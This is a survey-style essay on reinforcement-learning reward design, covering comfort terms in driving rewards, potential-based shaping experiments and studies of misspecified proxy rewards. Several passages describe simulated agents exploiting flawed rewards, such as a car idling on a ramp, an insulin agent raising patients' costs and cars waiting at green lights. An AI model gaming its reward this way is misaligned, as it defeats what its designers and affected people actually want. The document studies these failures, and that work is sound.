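Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Their experiments use a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

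Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed the discount factor, γ, and ranked them again. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained on it stayed fed for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

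Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards hand-written by experts, the correlations between scores under four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The score counts performance throughout training, so part of the difference may come from how fast the agents learned instead of which policy was optimal. Whatever its cause, the difference matters just as much to someone who tunes a comfort weight until the car drives smoothly and then switches to a newer algorithm.

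### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for this task and choose an algorithm and its settings, each in a one-hour session. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

Participants had only four numbers to set. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink, which earns 0.3 on nearly every step.

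Most participants (83%) picked reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A designer who made the same mistake with a car would probably rate sitting still as quite comfortable, and the accumulated comfort bonus could keep the car parked.

Many participants also abandoned better rewards than the ones they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues take this as evidence that people fit a reward to the algorithm they are using.

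Most participants were students, including 17 doctoral students and seven undergraduates, and each had an hour. A professional team has more time to find such mistakes. But the grid task had an agreed score to check a reward against, which comfort doesn't have.

Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several rewards as computer code, trains an agent on each, and revises the best one. In one example, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. Training on the best of eight rewards led to success 89% of the time, while training on the worst never did. These systems treat the reward as a tool for training, and a separate benchmark score measures how well the agent does the task. This is close to the separation Knox and colleagues asked for, if the benchmark score measures what people want.

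### Driving rewards since the audit

Driving papers have changed less. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers, sorts reward terms by purpose and by whether the agent receives them at every step or only occasionally. It has no category for terms that only help learning. It cites 38 studies that penalise drifting from the lane centre or planned path, and classes these penalties as safety terms. Knox and colleagues count nearly all such penalties as shaping. Some of the 38 studies may distinguish shaping from the true objective in their text, which the review's table of terms can't show, but the reviewers evidently organised the field without that distinction.

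Newer work also uses the lane-centre penalty. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines it with rewards for distance and speed, plus a final reward or penalty. The sum has no comfort term, and the paper describes it as balancing progress, safety and rule compliance.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) cites the audit as a main motivation for its own reward. It starts with a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. A person would wait, but under a badly designed reward the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a crash, so the car drives into the obstacle.

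One published reward function arranges its objectives in levels, inspired by rulebooks. Events that end the episode, such as crashes, come first, followed by traffic rules, then progress and the risk of a collision, then driving style, and finally comfort. It scales the terms to a common range and multiplies progress by 1, driving style by 1/4 and comfort by 1/16. The car maximises the sum. This makes the priorities easier to read than a set of hand-tuned weights, but it isn't a strict ranking, since a large gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of progress.

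Abouelazm and colleagues considered ranking progress last, as driving rulebooks often do, but decided against it because the agent might learn never to move. Although they call driving style and comfort "progress-shaping objectives", they add both directly to the reward without a potential function, so the comfort term can change which policy is optimal.

They removed the penalty for running out of time so that the blocked car could wait, but the driving-style term still penalises any speed below 4 metres per second. With their published weights, a stationary car loses 0.125 per step. The gentlest possible crash carries a penalty of 25, so without discounting, a car that has to wait more than 200 steps gets a higher return by crashing slowly at the start. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is at most 12.5, so the car should wait. Whether the reward solves the problem that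 prompted it therefore depends on the discount factor and the length of the episode.

### From jerk to felt comfort

The audit and the reviews record what designers measured. The driving papers mostly assume, without testing, that passengers feel more comfortable when those measures improve.

According to Abouelazm and colleagues, some researchers attribute passengers' discomfort to driving that feels risky, such as when the car follows too closely, and others attribute it to the vehicle's motion. Abouelazm and colleagues include only motion in their comfort term, because their risk term already covers closeness and they didn't want to count it twice. This avoids the overlapping penalties that Knox and colleagues warn about, but it also means that the reward accounts for passengers' fear through a term written to prevent crashes, and gives that fear much more weight than jolts.

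The same ride can be better on one view of comfort and worse on the other. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained cars to follow traffic through junctions with traffic lights and compared them with recorded human driving. The trained cars had less jerk than the human drivers and kept a smaller gap to the car in front, which counts as a gain in efficiency because more cars fit on the road. Their rides were more comfortable if comfort depends on motion, but may have been less comfortable if it depends on how risky the driving feels. Recordings of vehicle positions can't show which effect a passenger would notice more.

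The papers also use different scales for acceleration. Kumar and colleagues cite work on car-following models that puts comfortable acceleration at up to 2 metres per second squared and comfortable braking at about 4. Abouelazm and colleagues divide acceleration by a limit of 8 in both directions. An acceleration of 2 is therefore the upper limit of comfort on the first scale and a quarter of the maximum on the second. The penalty for it on the second scale is about 0.005 per step, compared with a reward of up to 1 for progress.

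Abouelazm and colleagues' scale for jerk is the largest acceleration divided by the length of a time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a jerk of 10 metres per second cubed is penalised as much as an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the same jerk is penalised as much as an acceleration of 0.5. A passenger's discomfort doesn't depend on the simulator's time step, so at most one of these ratios can be right for a given passenger. A study in which people rated rides with different amounts of jerk and acceleration could estimate the ratio directly. Abouelazm and colleagues evaluated their cars on collisions, progress, speed and similar measures, and reported neither jerk nor ratings.

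Ratings are also uncommon in the wider field. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists two common evaluation measures that are partly intended to assess comfort: distance from the lane centre and variation in speed along the route. Both are measured from the vehicle. A few studies measure a driver's stress or excitement, but they give the agent these measurements as information about its situation and do not reward it for improving them.

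### What people can judge by watching

Outside driving, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* makes a small comparison of human judgement with benchmark scores. Two of its authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they call naturalness. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. People seem to agree less about how a job should be done than about whether it got done, although two raters who worked on the project are too few to show how much less.

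Benchmark scores matched human ratings only weakly in tasks where a person's comfort is at stake. In one set of tasks, where robots assist a person with limited mobility, the correlation was 0.36 for completion and 0.29 for naturalness, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 for robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. That robot did badly on a separate reward meant to represent the patient's preferences, so the problem was measurable, but the main score didn't include it.

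People watching a video of a car ride can't feel its jerk, just as they can't see contact force, so testing a comfort term requires people in the vehicle or in a simulator that moves.

### Turning ratings into a weight

Suppose passengers accurately rate the comfort of their rides, and the ratings fall steadily as jerk rises. Jerk would then be a good proxy for discomfort, but the designer still wouldn't know how much later passengers would be willing to arrive in exchange for a smoother ride.

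Comparisons between whole trips come closer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward's ranking of sets of trips matches the ranking given by a person with a stake in the task. A designer could use this measure to check a comfort weight before training. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

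A few comparisons also leave the weight very uncertain. In the two-road example, if passengers prefer the smooth road to the rough road and the rough road to staying parked, their ranking is consistent with any penalty between 0.9 and 9. An indifference point would give a more precise estimate. If passengers were equally happy with the rough road in two steps and a smooth road in four, the two trips should have the same value. At γ = 0.9, the smooth trip is worth 7.29 and the rough trip is worth 9 minus the penalty, so the penalty should be 1.71.

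Passengers may not know their own indifference points, though. Someone who tells a researcher that a smooth ride is worth ten extra minutes may still book the faster car when late for work, so Knox and colleagues suggest watching what passengers do afterwards. But rebooking also depends on things like price and waiting time, so a designer would have to hold those constant while varying the ride.

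Knox and colleagues found a related difficulty with progress, which looks much easier to define than comfort. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, a service that always drops people halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. The value of a trip depends on what the passenger plans to do at the destination, and the value of a smooth ride presumably does too. A passenger hurrying to buy urgent medicine may not mind jolts that would annoy the same person on the way to buy a snack.

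The proposal to express every outcome in money runs into the same problem. A figure already exists for the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in that risk worth $11.60. A designer could estimate a price for jolts from what people pay for a smoother ride, but would need to know which people and which trips to base it on.

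## Experiments with comfort and posture terms given as potentials

A comfort potential does not change the optimal policy, yet simulated cars and robots trained with one have moved more gently. The best-documented case is *hierarchical potential-based reward shaping* (HPRS), a method that turns a list of requirements into a training reward. It developed from *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* (Aguilar, Berducci and colleagues, 2021), which rewarded the agent directly for comfort at every step. The same group moved comfort into a potential in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), a preprint last revised in October 2022. The journal version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), covers more tasks.

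### One potential for safety, target and comfort

HPRS uses the same three classes of requirement as Berducci and Grosu: safety, the target and comfort, in decreasing order of importance. Every requirement gets a score from 0 to 1 in each state. A safety score is either 0 or 1, while the other scores fall gradually as the violation gets worse. The potential Ψ is the sum of all the scores, each multiplied by the scores of every requirement in a more important class.

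In the main driving task, a car a tenth of normal size drives around a walled track. It must not hit the walls (safety) and has to complete a lap (target). The five comfort requirements are to stay near the middle of the track, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and change the controls smoothly. With S for the safety score, T for the target score and C₁ to C₅ for the comfort scores, the potential is

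Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

T is the fraction of the lap the car has completed, so comfort counts for more as the lap goes on. Ψ is 0 after a crash, 1 at the start and 7 at the end of a perfectly comfortable lap.

The true objective gives the agent a base reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. Berducci and colleagues say that this reward alone is completely ineffective in complex tasks, so they add Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) on every move. Their paper, like the constrained version by Berducci and Grosu, has a corollary stating that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

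Two of the comfort requirements concern the car's actions, whereas a potential assigns scores to states. According to the preprint's appendix, the driving agent observes its last three actions along with its sensor readings, so its state contains the information needed to score those two requirements.

### Training with and without the comfort scores

The journal version has eight simulated tasks: the cart and pole that Berducci and Grosu also use, a lunar lander, a two-legged walker on flat and on rough ground, the lap task, a variant in which the car follows another vehicle, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. For each task, Berducci and colleagues trained some agents on the full potential and others on a potential without the comfort scores. They then measured the share of steps on which each comfort requirement held. The lap task's results are the same in the preprint and the journal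 version:

| Comfort requirement | Without comfort scores | With comfort scores |
|---|---|---|
| Near the middle of the track | 33% | 39% |
| Above the minimum speed | 89% | 48% |
| Below the maximum speed | 36% | 99% |
| Gentle steering | 8% | 27% |
| Smooth control | 32% | 70% |

With the comfort scores, the share of steps within both speed limits rose from 25% to 47%, although the share meeting the lower limit fell from 89% to 48%. The combined share can be worked out from the two speed rows because a car can't be too slow and too fast at once. Aguilar and colleagues give the limits in their appendix as 2 and 3.5 metres per second. Cars without comfort scores were usually above the upper limit, and cars with them were often below the lower one. Slower driving may account for some of the smoother control, since a slow car makes more decisions in each bend and can change its steering less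 at each one.

In the car-following task, the car is supposed to stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from the vehicle ahead. Adding comfort scores reduced compliance with the minimum from 85% to 55% and raised compliance with the maximum from 61% to 90%. The share of steps within both limits barely changed, from 46% to 45%. Smooth control improved from 41% to 78%.

The two-legged walker kept its body level on 80% of steps on flat ground with the comfort scores and 33% without. The ant kept its actions within the effort limit on 59% of steps with the scores and 2% without. But the cart always met its one comfort requirement, with or without the scores, and the lander did no better with them. Berducci and colleagues conclude that comfort requirements helped in all the tasks, which overstates the results for the cart and the lander because they had almost no room to improve.

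They also conclude that HPRS ignores comfort when it conflicts with safety or the target. The comparison can't confirm this because it omits lap times and completion rates for the cars trained without comfort scores. Cars trained on the full potential avoided the walls in 97% of test runs but completed a safe lap in only 73%, so about a quarter of runs were safe but unfinished. The journal version lists a limit of 300 steps per episode, which is 30 seconds at ten decisions a second. On the longer of the two training tracks, a car has to average about 1.7 metres per second to finish within the limit, and the cars with comfort scores spent half their steps below 2 metres per second. It is therefore unclear whether the gentler driving kept some of them from finishing a lap.

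Berducci and colleagues also got fairly comfortable laps from a weighted sum of separate rewards for the seven requirements, in which each class of requirement had half the weight of the class above it. On a score that multiplies success by comfort, the weighted sum got 0.35 in the lap task, HPRS got 0.33, and a reward that experts had designed by hand got 0.20. The weighted sum did much worse than HPRS with the two-legged walker, at 0.20 against 0.48, so the potential's advantage was that it worked across more tasks.

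### Ties and unfinished training

Under the theorem, a comfort potential can make a lasting difference only when several policies are equally good. The agent has to settle on one of them, and the potential acts as a first guess that can influence which one. Such ties occur without discounting, because every lap that the car finishes in time has a return of exactly 1, whether the ride is jerky or smooth.

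But the driving agents were trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a late finish worth less. A quick lap of 60 decisions is worth 0.55, and a gentle lap of 90 is worth 0.41. On the shorter track, about 21 metres long, these laps correspond to average speeds of roughly 3.5 and 2.4 metres per second. Because their values differ, a tie can't explain why the car slowed down, though it could still explain smoother steering at the same speed.

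Ties are more plausible in the task of following another vehicle. The car has to stay behind a vehicle driving at 1.25 to 1.75 metres per second, so all safe laps take about the same time. Agents trained on the full potential finished 99% of these laps safely, and their controls were still much smoother than those of agents trained without the comfort scores.

The training algorithm complicates this explanation. The driving agents used soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. When two actions earn the same reward, the bonus makes choosing between them at random better than always choosing the same one. For a given bonus size, an agent that fully maximised this objective would make the same random choices with or without the potential. Ties can therefore explain the difference between the two groups only if training stopped before the agents fully maximised the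 objective.

Training may well have stopped too early. After a million steps, the lap agents still failed to complete a safe lap in more than a quarter of test runs. Completion rates were similar with the weighted sums and the hand-designed reward, so the track may just be difficult. If the agents hadn't finished learning, the potential could still be biasing them towards gentle driving, as an initial guess would.

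The comfort scores still made a large difference for the ant and the humanoid, which trained for far longer (130 million and 260 million steps) with a different algorithm. That doesn't show how the lap car would behave with more training, because a long run on one task may leave an agent further from the optimum than a short run on another. If the potential preserves the optimal policy and no policies tie for optimal, the gap between the two groups should shrink towards zero as the agents improve. Berducci and colleagues don't report how the gap changes during training, or whether a stronger optimiser would close it.

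### The finish line and the missing discount

The shaping may also have changed the objective. Policy invariance requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends. HPRS meets this condition after a crash, because every score is multiplied by a safety score of 0. After a completed lap, however, the potential is 2 plus the comfort scores at that moment. The proof in the journal version treats every next state as nonterminal and doesn't set the final potential to zero.

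If the training follows the formula as written, without a discount, the shaping rewards over an episode add up to the final potential minus 1. The car can therefore earn up to 5 for being comfortable as it crosses the finish line, five times the reward for completing the lap. A perfectly comfortable car that runs out of time 95% of the way round gets 5.7, while a car that finishes with comfort scores totalling 2 gets only 4, although HPRS is meant to rank the target above comfort.

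The final potential also affects safety. Under the base reward, a car that crashes and a car that never moves both score 0. With the final potential left in, the crash scores −1 and the car that never moves still scores 0, so some of the priority HPRS gives to safety may come from breaking the condition for policy invariance. *On The Sample Efficiency Of Abstractions And Potential-based Reward Shaping* (2024) analyses a related bias that comes from cutting episodes off after a fixed time.

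One possible explanation for gentle driving throughout the lap is that the shaping leaves out the discount, whereas a non-zero final potential rewards comfort only at the end. Both versions of the paper give the shaping as Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), which is correct without discounting, and the journal version states its corollary for that case. But both list a discount factor of 0.99 for training. With that discount, the plain difference gives the agent an extra reward of 1% of the potential on every step. This extra reward can total up to 7 if the car stays at the highest potential indefinitely, compared with 1 for reaching the target.

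On a real lap the total is smaller, because the lap is short and the potential starts low, but it can still change which lap is better. Suppose both cars move at a steady speed, and the comfort scores add up to 2 throughout the quick lap and 4 throughout the gentle one.

| Reward in training | Quick lap | Gentle lap |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Shaping with γ, final potential zero | −0.45 | −0.59 |
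| Shaping with γ, final potential left in | 1.74 | 1.84 |
| Shaping without γ, final potential zero | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| Shaping without γ, final potential left in | 2.82 | 3.72 |

Correct shaping lowers both returns by 1 and keeps the quick lap ahead by 0.14. Either error gives the gentle lap the higher return, and the missing discount has the larger effect. If the code matches the published formula, which is unverified, the agents may have slowed down because that was the best policy for the reward they received. Comfort would then be a direct term in that reward.

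Of the four explanations, the missing discount fits the lap results best because it accounts for both the lower speed and the smoother control. It also doesn't require a tie or unfinished training. Several explanations fit the results on the following task about equally well.

### A run that would separate the explanations

The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat. *Ecosyste.ms' reward_shaping*, a catalogue page for the published code, gives a single command that trains the lap car for a million steps. According to the page, the repository also includes trained agents.

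The decisive experiment would train cars with and without the comfort scores, using γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) as the shaping term and setting the potential to zero at every ending, including timeouts. If the difference in comfort disappeared, it must have come from errors in the original shaping, and restoring them one at a time would show how much each contributed. If the difference remained after a million steps but faded after ten million, the likely cause would be unfinished training. If it persisted between groups with the same lap times and completion rates, that would suggest ties between equally good policies.

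It would also help to record where on the track the car drives gently. A non-zero final potential by itself rewards the car for driving gently just before the finish. The missing discount rewards comfort around the whole track, and more strongly towards the end, because the potential multiplies comfort by progress.

The corrected reward might be harder to learn from. A comfortable car would earn 1 for finishing but lose up to 7 on its last move. Subtracting 7 from the potential of every state before the end would remove this loss, but the car would then earn a bonus for crashing, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents did for stepping into lava. Anyone running the test would therefore have to check that the cars still complete their laps, because a loss of comfort in cars that had failed to learn the task would be weak evidence about the original result.

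### A humanoid with the same terms in both forms

HPRS was never compared with a reward that gave exactly the same comfort scores directly. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) made that kind of comparison with posture in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and turn at commanded speeds. Its arms were fixed, and the policy controlled ten leg joints.

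The baseline reward mainly encouraged the robots to match the two commands. It also penalised falling, effort and abrupt changes in the joint commands, so smoothness was already part of the true objective. The three posture terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height close to 0.60 metres, and legs that moved symmetrically and pointed forwards. One group of robots trained on the baseline reward alone, a second had the posture terms added directly, and a third had them added as potentials. Each group had ten training runs.

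Jeon and colleagues tuned the baseline weights first, then kept them fixed while tuning the posture weights separately for each form. They arrived at posture weights of 5, 2 and 1 for the direct terms and 1 for each potential. The main comparison is thus between two tuned rewards that differ in their weights as well as in the form of their terms.

All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. Judged by the baseline reward alone, the potential group learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, which Jeon and colleagues call a marginal gain. The direct group finished slightly below the baseline group. The potential group's runs were more consistent, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct group and 2.025 for the baseline group.

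The potentials did affect how the robots ran. Robots trained on the baseline reward tended to turn their legs inwards and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this gait gives the robot sideways stability early in training, when it is still learning not to fall, and that the robot never unlearns it. Both forms of the posture terms corrected the problem. The potential group also scored higher on the baseline reward, so its straighter legs are consistent with the theorem. The potential probably helped the robots find a better policy for the existing objective than the baseline group found.

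Height gives a better test of whether a posture term expresses a preference. Robots trained with the direct term ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, very close to the target of 0.60, while those trained with the potential averaged 0.639. That departure might please a designer who meant the target only as a hint, but the direct term would have better served one who needed the robot to stay at 0.60 metres, since the potential missed by about 4 centimetres. Jeon and colleagues don't report the baseline group's height, so it isn't possible to tell how far, if at all, the potential moved the robots towards the target.

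They also varied the weight of each posture term in turn, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the terms were added directly to the reward, large weights made the robots concentrate on posture and do worse at the task. A strong reward for staying upright was particularly harmful, because a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns. Results were far less sensitive to the weights when the terms were given as potentials, which is roughly what policy invariance predicts. This makes tuning much easier for a designer who only wants to help the robot learn, but a weight that hardly changes the result is useless for choosing how much comfort matters.

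Jeon and colleagues offer another sign that the potentials had little influence on the final policy. The robots soon earned nearly the maximum from the direct terms, while the rewards from the potentials stayed centred on zero. This is weaker evidence than the weight test, because rewards for changes in a bounded score must average near zero over a long run, whatever the robot's posture.

Their shaping also leaves out the discount, this time on purpose. Training was less stable with γ in the shaping formula, so they used the plain difference in potentials and kept a discount factor of 0.99 in the learning algorithm. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance.

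The omission probably matters much less here than in HPRS. If the software applies all the published weights on the same scale, the omission adds at most 0.01 per step of direct reward for height, compared with up to 2 from the direct height term and up to 15 for matching the commanded speed and turn. In the lap task, the extra reward can reach 0.07 per step and competes with a single reward of 1 at the end.

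HPRS also includes a humanoid whose comfort requirements include an upright posture. Adding the comfort scores raised the share of steps the robot spent upright from 35% to 50%. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' finding that potentials can affect posture, but it isn't a replication, since no group received the same scores directly rather than as potentials.

Each of Jeon and colleagues' training runs levelled off in about half an hour on one computer. A run can level off because the policy is optimal or because the algorithm is stuck, and the inward-turned legs suggest that the baseline runs were stuck. A longer run or a stronger optimiser might find the straighter gait without posture terms. It might also move the potential group's running height further from 0.60 metres, since the baseline reward doesn't include height.

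## Experiments with priorities rewarded directly

When a designer adds a comfort term to the task reward, the two can compete, as they did in the humanoid robots that neglected running in favor of posture. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) multiply the two terms instead. Their simulated cars earn reward only for progress along a route, and discomfort, speeding and other faults reduce that reward.

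### Progress multiplied by comfort

The reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step, so a whole trip offers at most 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car follows a rule and lower while the car breaks that rule. Driving in an oncoming lane gives a factor of 0, for example, and heading for a collision within the next second gives 0.5. Crashing or running a red light ends the episode and subtracts T = 1.

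Comfort is another of the factors. The software checks six quantities, including acceleration, jerk and how fast the car turns, against fixed thresholds. If the car exceeds n of them, the factor is

p = 1 − 0.5 × n/6

Even the roughest driving therefore still earns half of the progress reward. The factor can't fall to zero because an untrained car always drives roughly and would otherwise have nothing to learn from. In the CARLA simulator, the reduction lasts for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At its average speed, the trained car covers about 228 metres in that time, so exceeding one threshold on a one-kilometre training route removes about 1.9 of the 100 points.

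Multiplying removes the incentive to stay parked that the comfort bonus created, because a stationary car makes no progress and earns nothing, however comfortable it is. But the reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues used in their audit, because it gives about 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and none to a car that never moves. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small because a larger one could discourage cars from driving at all early in training.

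Their other simulator, nuPlan, runs 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. A car that finished its route early had no further reason to avoid a crash, so they added a bonus for every step the car survives, worth up to 60 of the 100 points. Without discounting, a car that stops at once now scores 60 and one that crashes halfway scores about 50. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the scores are about 31 and 35, so crashing once again scores higher than stopping.

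In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues tested the cars on 36 routes, each with between 5 and 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. CaRL scored 64. Roach, an earlier planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 22, and a rule-based planner given advance information about which hazard is coming scored 73. On 1,118 nuPlan scenes, CaRL scored 91.3 when the surrounding traffic did not react to the car and 90.6 when it did. The best earlier learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7 under the same two conditions.

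CARLA's driving score ignores comfort, so CaRL's gain there doesn't show whether the ride became more or less comfortable. The nuPlan score includes comfort, with a weight of 2 out of 16 in its weighted average. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version whose reward is a sum of progress, comfort, speed compliance and time to collision, in the same proportions as the benchmark. In non-reactive traffic, its comfort score was 97, compared with 89 for the version with the multiplied reward, and its overall score rose to 93.9. It also trained for twice as long, which may account for part of the gain.

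### Cars that stood still

Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules compute these desired values at every step. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on this reward and on their own reward, using two *mini-batch* sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over for each update of the policy. The table gives driving scores in CARLA.

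| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, cars trained on Roach's reward didn't drive at all on many routes. A car at the start of its route is already in the right place and pointing the right way, so it gets the reward for position and orientation without moving and misses only the reward for speed. To do better, it has to learn to accelerate and steer together. By the end of training, the cars had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

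Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape such a trap. Quadrupling the mini-batch also cuts the number of updates to a quarter for a fixed amount of driving, so these cars may have needed longer training. However, Jaeger and colleagues' own reward did better with the same reduction in updates.

A failure to optimise can look just like a flaw in the objective. Comparing the returns of the good and bad behaviour under the training reward can distinguish them. If good driving has the higher return, the algorithm failed to find it, and better training should help. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, better training will only make it more common. Standing still seems to be a failure to optimise, because a moving car could collect speed reward that the stationary car gives up, and the same reward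 produced much better driving with the small mini-batch.

The version of CaRL with added terms has a similar trap, because a stationary car gets full marks for speed compliance, comfort and time to collision, which make up 11/16 of the weight. In nuPlan the cars avoided the trap because they start each scene at the recorded human driver's speed, and because traffic that doesn't react to them can hit a car that stops. In CARLA the same reward led to worse driving. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend it only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

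Roach's reward also seems to have flaws in the objective. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car gets the full reward for speed. Early in training, some cars learned to wait at green lights until the next red, which earns this reward with little risk of a crash. Many later started to drive through, but even fully trained cars slowed from about 4 to 3 metres per second as they approached a green light, presumably because this made them more likely to catch a red one. The episode also ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the lane that a route planner has chosen. On a motorway this forces the car to change lanes at a fixed point, even if it has to stop and wait for a gap, and more training would not correct that.

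The gap between 64 and 22 overstates the advantage of the simple reward, because the final CaRL model trained for 300 million steps instead of 10 million and had a longer view of the road. In the smaller experiment, the two rewards scored 38 and 34, each at its better mini-batch size, with standard deviations of 3 and 7 points between training runs. The experiments are stronger evidence that the simple reward works in large-scale training than that it improves driving at a small scale.

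### Wrong weights and wrong measures

CaRL's reward has almost the same optimum as the CARLA driving score, and more training raised that score. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a true reward not used in training. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

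| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities from the true reward | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the area | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to estimate how often each error does harm, but the pattern is consistent with the theory that a wrong measure is more dangerous than a wrong weight. Two of the harmless proxies put too little weight on smoothness, one by underpenalising acceleration in traffic and the other abrupt movement in the video game *Riverraid*. However, longer training on the *Riverraid* proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so a smoothness weight that does no harm in larger networks can still do harm after longer training.

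In the traffic environment, one proxy replaced commuting time with average speed. An automated car controlled by a small neural network merged onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. With larger networks, the car waited on the ramp, as it did later in work by Laidlaw and colleagues. The behaviour changed abruptly as network size increased, as it did for four of the five harmful proxies, so tests on a smaller network would have given little warning. Allowing the car to adjust its acceleration more finely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

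In the epidemic environment, the agent tightens, loosens or maintains restrictions on a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy leaves out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. They kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they scored very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues consider this policy harmful because people may resent restrictions when they see no sign of an outbreak.

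The third environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes who receives insulin from the agent. The proxy is a medical measure of risk, while the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units.

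A designer could easily have missed these problems, because in most of the harmful cases the proxy and the true reward still correlated positively across test runs, even after training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did poorly on at least one task.

### Later tests of the same environments

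Laidlaw and colleagues retrained agents in these environments and reversed the roles in the diabetes task, making the patient's health the true reward and the cost of treatment the proxy. In both versions, an agent that optimises one priority neglects the other. The researchers' choice of true reward determines whether an agent that spends more on insulin to keep the patient healthier has exploited its reward.

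The table shows the true reward in the two medical environments; higher (less negative) values are better. The penalty is again for departing from the base policy.

| Policy | Epidemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −10.7 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.7 | −43.4 |

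With the penalty, the agents did better than the base policy in both environments. They achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward for blood glucose, but only about 16% for the epidemic.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead corrects the proxy reward using choices between pairs of runs, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy had overrated. With the corrected rewards, performance held up during longer training in the traffic and epidemic environments but eventually got worse again in the glucose environment. A program made the choices by applying the true reward with some random error, so the experiment doesn't test whether patients or commuters could give feedback that accurate.

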